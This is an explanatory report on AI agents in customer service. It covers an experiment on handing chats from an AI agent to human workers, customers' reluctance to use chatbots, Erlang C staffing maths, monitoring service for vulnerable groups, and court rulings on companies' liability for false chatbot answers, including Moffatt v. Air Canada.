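Overall, the supervising workers' chats were about 3% shorter, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. A repeat contact, meaning that the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, followed 43% of all chats. But the AI agent took so few of the chats that these averages are a poor measure of its effect. In the chats it could take, duration fell by about 15% and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which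 could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. So the AI agent certainly left customers less pleased and probably left slightly more problems unsolved.

The workers took over about two-thirds of the AI agent's chats. To see how well this worked, the researchers paired 11,069 of them with similar chats that a human had handled from start to finish.

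| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

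The researchers estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients as percentages, which gives a 64.6% fall in the last row. The table shows the converted figures.

When a person took over from the AI after a technical failure, customers waited longer but were as satisfied, and as likely to have their problem solved, as if they had started with a person. Takeover came too late when customers were already frustrated. Workers sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and were less likely to volunteer an explanation or offer to follow up (44% compared with 58%). The workers were just as polite, but they asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions.

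Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers had given up on chats that seemed impossible to save. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a fee for each chat, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats that the AI agent couldn't take. A worker who spent ten minutes winning back an angry customer would have earned no more than one who closed the chat in three.

Losses were smaller when workers stepped in earlier, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI agent, but it didn't randomly assign chats to early or late takeover, so workers may have stepped in early on the chats that looked easiest to save. The paired chats were also matched only on how they began, including the customer's mood in the first message. Customers in the frustrated group became frustrated later, while some of their human-handled counterparts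 never did, so part of the 6-point rise would have occurred with any service. Ratings come from only 17% of chats. Even so, a company has little to lose by handing over at the first sign of trouble, and the only advantage of waiting is lower staff costs.

Having workers supervise the AI agent raised ratings by 0.09 points in the chats it couldn't take, apparently because workers switched away from those chats less often. A team that only supervised might spot frustration sooner, but it would lose this benefit, forget how ordinary cases work, and spend its days with customers the AI agent had just failed to help.

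The results aren't broken down by customers' age, disability or language, so they don't show who recovers from a failed chat, though there are reasons to expect differences. The software inferred frustration from the customer's words, so, like Commonwealth Bank's, it may miss people who hide their confusion or write in a second language, who would then reach a worker late or not at all. The experiment also involved written chat, and a phone caller whom the system mishears may become frustrated before it has identified what she wants.

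### Why many customers would rather skip the bot

Even when handover works, many people dislike going through a bot first. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) reports a survey of 400 people about a recent customer service contact. Chatbots had solved 34% to 42% of their problems and human agents 79% to 87%, though about three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute to begin.

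The researchers then tested whether people weigh these advantages sensibly. Nearly 600 participants made 33 choices between two channels. The first had a queue followed by a guaranteed solution. The second started at once but might fail, which would put them in a queue for a second server. Participants then had to sit through three of their own choices in real time, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. Anyone who only wanted to save time would have chosen the second channel about half the time, or in 5.5 of every 11 choices.

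In experiments reported in an earlier version of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, participants were reluctant to use a service channel whose first stage might not solve their problem, which the researchers call gatekeeper aversion. Even when the channel always had two stages of known length, participants chose it only 4.5 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.3 times when waits were longer. Adding a risk that the first stage would fail put more people off. Their reluctance wasn't mainly a dislike of machines. When a person and a chatbot offered exactly the same process, participants split almost evenly between them, and calling the first stage a chatbot made a further difference only when waits were longer. The published version also reports that people used the chatbot less when more was at stake.

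The waits in these experiments lasted seconds, and participants knew the odds. Real customers have to guess them, and some are right to expect poor odds. In the earlier example, a human call takes 12 minutes including the wait, a successful AI call takes 4, and the AI agent resolves 88% of the majority's contacts and 55% of the minority's. Suppose a failed AI call takes 10 minutes before the customer reaches the queue. Starting with the AI agent then takes a majority customer 6.2 minutes on average, about half as long as going straight to a person. It takes a minority customer 12.1 minutes, so she saves no time and has a much more tiresome call. She is right to want to skip the AI agent, and a company that treats her preference as a prejudice to overcome will waste her time.

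Part of the remedy is to reduce the time customers lose when the AI agent fails. If a good handover and a place near the front of the queue cut her second stage from 12 minutes to 8, her average falls to 10.3 minutes and the AI agent is worth a try. Kagan and colleagues estimated that a shorter queue after a chatbot's failure could also cut staffing costs, by 11.5% to 14.7% at best, because more people would be willing to start with the chatbot. Telling people the average time for each channel made more of them choose the chatbot when waits were long. When waits were short, it helped if the chatbot told customers that it couldn't solve a problem instead of always proposing something. All of these measures treat customers better than keeping them with the chatbot by hiding the option to speak to a person.

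### How many people it takes

Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It starts from the load, the hours of work that arrive in each hour:

**load = calls per hour × minutes per call ÷ 60**

The chance that a caller has to wait depends on the load *a* and the number of agents *c*:

**chance of waiting = X ÷ (S + X)**

Here X is (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. The mean wait follows from that chance:

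**mean wait = chance of waiting × minutes per call ÷ (c − a)**

Suppose a manager expects the AI agent to pass on 60 calls an hour and assumes each will take 10 minutes, the average in the old call centre. The load is 10. With 12 agents, X is about 12,526 and S about 15,348, so 45% of callers wait, and the mean wait over all callers is 0.45 × 10 ÷ 2, or about 2.2 minutes.

But the old average included quick questions about balances and opening hours. The AI agent now handles those, and the calls it passes on average 12 minutes. The load is now 12, so each of the 12 human agents has a full hour of work every hour. Calls don't arrive evenly, so agents are sometimes idle, and because they can't make up that time later, the queue keeps growing.

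| Calls per hour | Minutes per call | Agents | Callers who wait | Mean wait | Callers who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 12 | 45% | 2.2 min | 2% |
| 60 | 12 | 12 | All, eventually | Grows without limit | All, eventually |
| 60 | 12 | 13 | 70% | 8.5 min | 20% |
| 60 | 12 | 14 | 48% | 2.9 min | 4% |

A two-minute error in the estimated length of a call can mean that callers get no service instead of good service. Adding a fourteenth agent cuts the share of callers who wait longer than California's 15-minute limit from 20% to 4%. If staff spend 70% of their paid time taking calls, the company has to employ 20 people to have 14 available.

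The callers who most need a person also tend to have the longest calls. If 10 of the 60 callers each hour need an interpreter and their calls take 20 minutes, the load rises to 13.3 and the mean wait with 14 agents rises from 2.9 minutes to roughly 16. Adding one more agent cuts the wait to about 4.5 minutes. A manager who forecasts from the average call will miss this increase, and all callers will wait longer.

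The formula assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady rate and that nobody hangs up. Real callers do hang up, which keeps the queue from growing forever but leaves some people without help. The assumption of a steady rate is more dangerous, because an AI agent can fail many callers at once, whereas callers to an ordinary call centre have problems more or less independently. Suppose 14 human agents can handle 70 escalations an hour. If an update makes the AI agent worse at hearing names and escalations rise from 60 to 90 an hour, the queue grows by 20 callers an hour, minus those who hang up. The company needs a plan for a surge like this, such as returning to the previous version, moving trained staff from other work, and offering callbacks in the order people called.

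### A right for everyone or a line for some

A company could manage with fewer human agents by reserving them for the customers who need them most. Sending one group straight to a person costs little compared with what automation saves, as the earlier example showed. But these customers are hard to identify. Unless the company already has the relevant information, as Chinese phone companies know their customers' ages, customers have to volunteer it.

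FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024) surveyed 1,500 UK adults, some of them face to face to include people who aren't online. Only about four in ten vulnerable customers had told any financial firm about their circumstances, according to FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms*. A support line for people who have registered a need could therefore miss most of those it is for. The reasons for not telling firms included embarrassment (37%), fear of different treatment (24%) and fear of a worse deal (23%), according to MPA's *Many vulnerable customers do not get needed support*. These fears are understandable when the firm also sells loans and insurance. Only 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to speak up, according to Health & Protection, and the FCA found that mainly digital firms had particular trouble spotting vulnerability.

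Older people may be the hardest to reach in this way. In an undated survey by the review site Smart Money People, 80% of vulnerable people aged 55 or over had never told a provider about their vulnerability. Many deaf or forgetful 80-year-olds don't think of themselves as vulnerable or disabled, so they would never ring a number that the company advertises for "vulnerable" or "disabled" customers.

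In the FCA's research, 58% of those who spoke up said the firm took action to give them the support they needed. That is a reason to let customers tell the company what they need, but about four in ten took the risk of speaking up and didn't report getting that help. Customers shouldn't have to take that risk just to reach a person.

The main objection to offering everyone a person is that it would lengthen queues. When a W3C group discussed a simple route to human help in 2016, one participant on its mailing list warned that it could undermine phone menus and bring back the long delays of the past. The concern has some basis. If easier access raises the number of calls in the example from 60 to 75 an hour, the work would keep 15 agents constantly busy, so 14 can't keep up. Adding three agents, for a total of 17, would bring the mean wait to about 3.1 minutes. That is about a fifth more staff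 for a quarter more calls, because larger teams absorb uneven demand better.

For the same reason, a separate line is an expensive way to help a minority of callers. Suppose 12 of the 60 callers each hour belong to the group, and the company moves 3 of its 14 agents to a line for them. The group now waits 12.9 minutes on average and everybody else waits 4.9, up from 2.9 minutes in the shared queue. Getting both waits back below 3 minutes takes 16 agents, 4 of them on the separate line.

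Giving the group priority in a shared queue works better. If all 14 agents answer everyone but take callers from the group first, those callers wait about 30 seconds and the others about 3.5 minutes, with no extra staff. This also removes most of the worry about misuse, because even if people who don't need priority claim it until half of all callers have it, priority callers still wait only about 45 seconds and the rest about 5 minutes. The company can therefore offer priority to anyone who says phone calls are difficult for them, without asking why or demanding proof, which would deter honest callers more than impatient ones.

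Priority can't replace particular skills. An agent who doesn't speak Vietnamese can't help a caller who speaks nothing else, however quickly he answers, and the same is true of sign language by video. A small separate team is unavoidable here, and it can have long waits. By the figures above, at 12 calls an hour, three Vietnamese speakers would leave callers waiting nearly 13 minutes, and a fourth would cut that to about 2. For a language with two calls an hour, the company will do better to use interpreters from an outside service, which can share its staff among many companies, and to allow for the longer calls in its own staffing.

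## Checking the service after launch and paying for its errors

Most companies know what a customer has bought and what she owes, but not whether she is hard of hearing, reads poorly or speaks English as a second language. A company can therefore fail one of these groups for months after launch while its overall figures look healthy. To detect this, it has to identify some of the group's contacts with customer service and check how they ended.

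### Finding a group that isn't in the records

| Source | Whom it gets wrong | Privacy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Support needs that customers volunteer | Most vulnerable customers never mention them, and those who do may be better than others at getting help | The company holds health details that customers fear it will use against them |
| Language chosen in the menu | People whose language isn't on offer, and bilingual people who would manage well in English | Slight, though language can hint at ethnic origin |
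| Relay calls | Deaf people who use captions or avoid the phone, and callers the system cuts off before the operator announces the relay | The log marks the account holder as disabled |
| Repeated recognition failures | Callers with a bad line or a television on, and people who hang up at the first failure | The company has to keep voice recordings, from which software might infer illness or origin |
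| Paid test callers | Real customers who give up sooner than someone on a fee | Slight, because testers agree to take part |
| Follow-up surveys | People who can't read the survey or have given up on the company | Respondents have to reveal sensitive details |

The language a customer chooses is the most useful of these for everyday monitoring, because the phone system logs it on every call and customers have a reason to choose accurately. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* shows what an organisation can measure when it holds such details. White patients got a response within one business day to 68.5% of the message threads they started, compared with 65.7% for Black patients and 63.9% for Hispanic patients. Staff answering messages probably wouldn't notice such small gaps. The figures count responses, so they don't show whether the patients'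 problems were solved.

Repeated speech recognition failures are a good reason to transfer a caller to a person, but comparing misheard callers with everyone else doesn't show whether the system mishears some groups more than others. Misheard callers will have fewer problems solved even if mishearing is equally common in every group.

A marker that often misidentifies customers makes a real gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the company resolves 75% of contacts from people with limited English and 85% of the rest. It uses the Spanish menu option to identify the first group, but only 60% of the people who choose Spanish have limited English. The resolution rate among callers who choose Spanish will be 79%, so the 10-point gap will look like 6 points.

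Surveys can even make the worse-served group look better served. Suppose 30% of the customers in this group whose problem was solved answer the survey, but only 10% of those whose problem wasn't. The survey will then show a 90% resolution rate for the group. If other customers answer at the same rate whether or not their problem was solved, the survey will show 85% for them. In health research, Roberts, Yao and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Income Disparities and Nonresponse Bias in Surveys of Patient Experience* that studies finding no meaningful disparities in US hospital surveys had data only on the surveys that patients returned. A company should at least record who didn't answer and telephone some of them.

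A company that records disabilities to protect disabled customers also creates a list that a sales team could misuse. EU data protection law puts extra limits on data about health and ethnic origin, and the EU's highest court has applied those limits to facts that an organisation infers. A company can reduce the risk by storing group labels apart from customer accounts, reporting only totals and deleting the labels after each check. Better still, it can use data it already holds, such as a bank's record of dates of birth, and pay test callers to represent groups whose members it would otherwise have to guess.

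### How many contacts to check

The number of contacts needed from each group depends on the two resolution rates, *a* and *b*:

**contacts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²**

As in the speech-test formula, the constants limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

| Resolution in the two groups | Contacts needed from each | Random contacts needed if one group is 2% of the total |
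|---|---|---|
| 85% and 55% | 33 | 1,650 |
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 12,500 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 45,000 |

The last column is the number of contacts a company has to draw at random to find enough members of the small group. It needs fewer if it compares the group with everyone else in the sample, because the average for thousands of other customers is very precise. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75% then takes about 120 contacts from the group, which means drawing about 6,000 at random. If the company can identify group members only by asking, and one customer in five answers, it has to ask 30,000 people.

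Targeted sampling is much cheaper. If the group makes up 20% of callers in certain postcodes, about 750 answers from those postcodes would be enough. Members of the group who live elsewhere may differ, for example by having fewer neighbours to help them with a call, so some of the sample should come from outside those postcodes.

These figures count each contact as independent evidence, but repeated calls by the same person are not independent. Herron and colleagues make the same point about several recordings of one speaker. If 50 test callers each make five calls, and the results of each person's calls are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), the 250 calls provide about as much evidence as 114 independent calls.

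Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A company that tests one group of callers every month has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a year even if none exists. When it finds a gap, it should draw a second sample. In the meantime, it should send the group's callers to staff if a failure could leave them unable to pay rent or without insurance.

### Four measures and how to flatter them

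A company should report at least four measures for each group, all of which it can improve without helping anyone.

| Measure | How a company can flatter it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution confirmed by the customer | Ask at the end of the call, before a false completion comes to light, or count silence as a yes | Ask after the next bill, and compare the answer with the account |
| Repeat contact | Count only calls from the same number within a few days, or log the second call as a new problem | Match contacts by account across phone and chat for at least one billing cycle |
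| Abandonment | Leave out very short calls, and calls that the system ended | Count every contact from the moment it connects |
| Wait for a human | Start the clock when the system recognises the request, or count a callback as no wait | Start at the first request or second failure, and report how many never reached anyone |

Repeat contacts and customer surveys are harder to manipulate together than separately. If a company hides its phone number, repeat contacts fall because people give up, but some of those people will tell a surveyor that their problem remains. New York City's proposed rule would make businesses count repeat contacts, so that count would be most useful alongside a measure of resolution.

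A manager can also hide a bad result by merging groups. Herron and colleagues accept that a tester may have to combine groups with too few speakers under "other", but warn that this obscures the people in that category. A company with 40 Tagalog callers and 40 Korean callers a month could instead combine several months of data for each language. It should also compare contacts about the same kind of problem, since a group with more disputed debts will have a lower resolution rate than one that mostly asks for balances.

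### What Air Canada had to pay

Checking a service after launch doesn't refund customers for its errors. The best-known case of a customer recovering money is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt turned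 down.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed to the correct page on its website and to its contract terms, but never filed the terms.

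Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website like any other page, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

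Moffatt received C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for the tribunal's fees, a total of C$812.02. The decision contains two arithmetic errors of C$10, both in the airline's favour, so the fare difference should have been C$670.88. The award included nothing for the time Moffatt spent on 15 months of forms and emails.

Moffatt won without a lawyer, partly because he had a screenshot of the chat. A customer who talks to a voice agent has no screenshot and may not be able to write down what she hears. The company usually has a recording, but she has to know she can ask for it. A company that wants to treat callers fairly should text or email them a short record of every promise, in the language of the call.

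### Rulings since Moffatt

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its website chatbot had described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic surgery, which they weren't. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate text, and that people know AI makes mistakes. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment.

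The court rejected all three arguments. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it controlled the chatbot. The judges knew of no general distrust of AI, and thought many people trusted a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the company would probably not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. They did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

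The judgment mainly helps future patients. Aesthetify must stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each repeat, and it must pay the association €260 in costs. Patients who had relied on the chatbot weren't part of the case and received nothing from it. The company can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the two cases as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell customers. That fits Hamm better than Moffatt, where the airline lost because it was careless and might have won if it had proved thorough testing. The law firm found no similar US decision as of June 2026. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

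Other German rulings concern people whom an AI system described falsely. One, reported in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), involved the chatbot Grok. Another held Google responsible for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders welcomed the Google ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) as the accountability AI needs. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management. These rulings weaken the same excuses, but a customer with a wrong bill has a simpler case because the company was talking to her about her own account.

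By contrast, a Chinese court did not hold an AI developer liable for its system's error. A man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Gowling WLG, a law firm, explains that Chinese courts consider whether the provider was at fault and don't treat an AI system's promise of compensation as the provider's own. Liang had asked a general assistant a general question, whereas a customer whose phone company's AI agent promises her $45 would have a better argument, since the company put the agent there to handle refunds.

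Customers find it harder to enforce a promise made by an AI than to get compensation for false information it gave, even from the company that deployed it. In 2026 a Toronto BMW dealer's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, a figure that was actually his loan balance. He asked for more, and a salesperson withdrew the offer and proposed C$20,000. UCDA, a car dealers' association, argues that no contract existed, because he had made a counteroffer and a buyer or seller can generally revoke an offer. According to The Drive, the dealer reinstated the full sum only after CBC News called, but few customers with a wrong bill can get a broadcaster involved.

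A reasonable objection to making companies honour everything their AI agents say is that customers should not be entitled to keep a windfall they knew was a mistake. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites an anonymous online post about a UK business whose chat assistant offered a customer 80% off, after which he ordered goods worth over £8,000. Compensating people for losses they suffered by relying on a plausible answer, as in Moffatt, avoids this problem.

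### Why most losses stay where they fell

Someone who loses money to an AI agent's error has to notice it, complain and persuade the company, so the chance of a refund is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose an AI agent leaves 10,000 customers with a wrong $45 charge. If half notice, a fifth of those complain and 80% of the complaints succeed, 800 people get their money back. The company returns $36,000 and keeps $414,000. These percentages are invented, but each is likely to be lower for customers with limited English. Going to court helps even less, since Moffatt's tribunal fees alone, at C$125, were about twice the $45 charge.

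The US has an unusually large public complaint system. Companies closed about 5.4 million complaints with an explanation or some form of relief in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). An explanation costs a company little. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) finds that the share of complaints ending in a payment has been falling, and that the company involved is one of the strongest predictors of the outcome.

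Companies are also slightly less likely to answer some customers on time. *Examining persistent inequities in financial complaint resolution for older Americans and veterans* (Sun, He and Kejriwal, 2026) analysed over 1.27 million complaints to the CFPB from 2014 to 2022 and estimated the chance of a timely answer, adjusting for state, product, year and neighbourhood deprivation. The Washington Times (2026) reports the figures.

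| Chance of a timely answer | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| People aged 62 or over | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Service members and veterans | 96.9% | 99.1% |

At first, companies answered older people's complaints late slightly less often than the general public's, but by the end they did so twice as often, at 1.2% compared with 0.6%. That gap amounts to only about 65 extra late answers among the 10,788 complaints from older people in 2022. The researchers don't treat it as evidence of discrimination, because older people's complaints may be harder to resolve. An answer counts as late if the company missed its deadline, usually 15 days, so the study doesn't measure how long people waited or whether they got their money.

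The groups also depend on people choosing to tick a box. An older person who didn't tick it counts as a member of the general public. A company's list of needs that customers volunteered has the same weakness.

People who never complain leave a bigger gap in the data than late answers do. In *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice*, Gruet reports Kejriwal's argument that the study understates the problem because it covers only those who knew about the system and managed to use it. Kejriwal suggests a service that helps older people and veterans write better complaints. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) supports his point with data on complaints to a city's 311 line, the US number for non-emergency problems. It compared complaints from buildings in similar physical condition and found that neighbourhoods that complained less than expected had lower incomes and rents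 and more residents with limited English. A company that uses complaints to decide which customers its AI agent is failing would probably focus on the wrong customers.

### Compensation, penalties and publicity

If customers don't claim, a company or regulator can make payment automatic, punish failures, or publish them.

| | Automatic compensation | Penalties | Published failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
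| Who gets the money | The customer, without asking | Usually the state | Nobody |
| Which failures it reaches | Those the company's records reveal | Those a regulator can prove | Any that an honest sample finds |
| How a company can avoid it | Make fewer promises, or log fewer failures | Settle, or argue over each violation | Choose flattering groups and definitions |
| Where it works best | False completions and missed deadlines | Deliberate obstruction and false records | Markets where customers can leave |

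In Britain, phone and internet companies in a scheme backed by the regulator, Ofcom, automatically pay customers a fixed sum when a repair is late or an engineer misses an appointment. The same approach would suit an AI agent's promises. Every night, software can compare the refunds the agent has promised with the credits on customers' accounts. If a $45 refund is missing after five days, the company would pay it plus a fixed sum for the trouble, even if the customer hasn't noticed.

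This misses customers who never received a promise, such as those the system cut off. It could also encourage a company to have its AI agent promise less, so the payment should also apply when a customer waits too long to reach a person.

Britain's rules for reimbursing people tricked into making a bank transfer, in force since October 2024, are a weaker model because victims have to report the fraud. Banks can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. Customers who are refused can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to consumers and can award up to £445,000. *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law* reports that new complaints to the service rose from 199,025 to 305,918 in 2024/25, and that the service has recently missed all its own time targets.

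The right size for a payment or fine depends on what share of failures lead to one. In the earlier worked example, human agents for the minority cost the company an extra $18 for each failure they prevented. If the company had to pay more than $18 for every failure, it would save money by providing the human agents. If only half of the failures led to a payment, each payment would have to exceed $36. If customers had to complain to be paid and only 5% did, each payment would have to exceed $360, which is far more than any company pays over a router.

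The same calculation applies to fines. New York City's highest proposed fine, $3,500, would be enough if the city caught about one failure in 194, which is unlikely when each failure involves only a few minutes of a phone call. Fines also don't compensate the customer unless the regulator recovers her money too. New York's consumer agency can seek restitution as well as penalties, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

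Publishing failure rates is the least expensive of these measures, and it can reveal failures that no individual customer would report. The rates help only if someone acts on them, which a regulator or a public body that renews the contract can do. Customers who can't switch, such as Direct Express cardholders, can't do much with a bad score. The figures have to come from test callers or an outside auditor, because a company that would lose a contract over failures on its Korean line has an incentive to define failure narrowly.

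Automatic payment should cover failures that appear in the company's own records, starting with broken promises. Published results from test callers should cover customers whose problems don't appear there. Large fines are best kept for companies that falsify their records or test results, since a regulator can prove a record false with a single audit, without finding each customer who lost $45.
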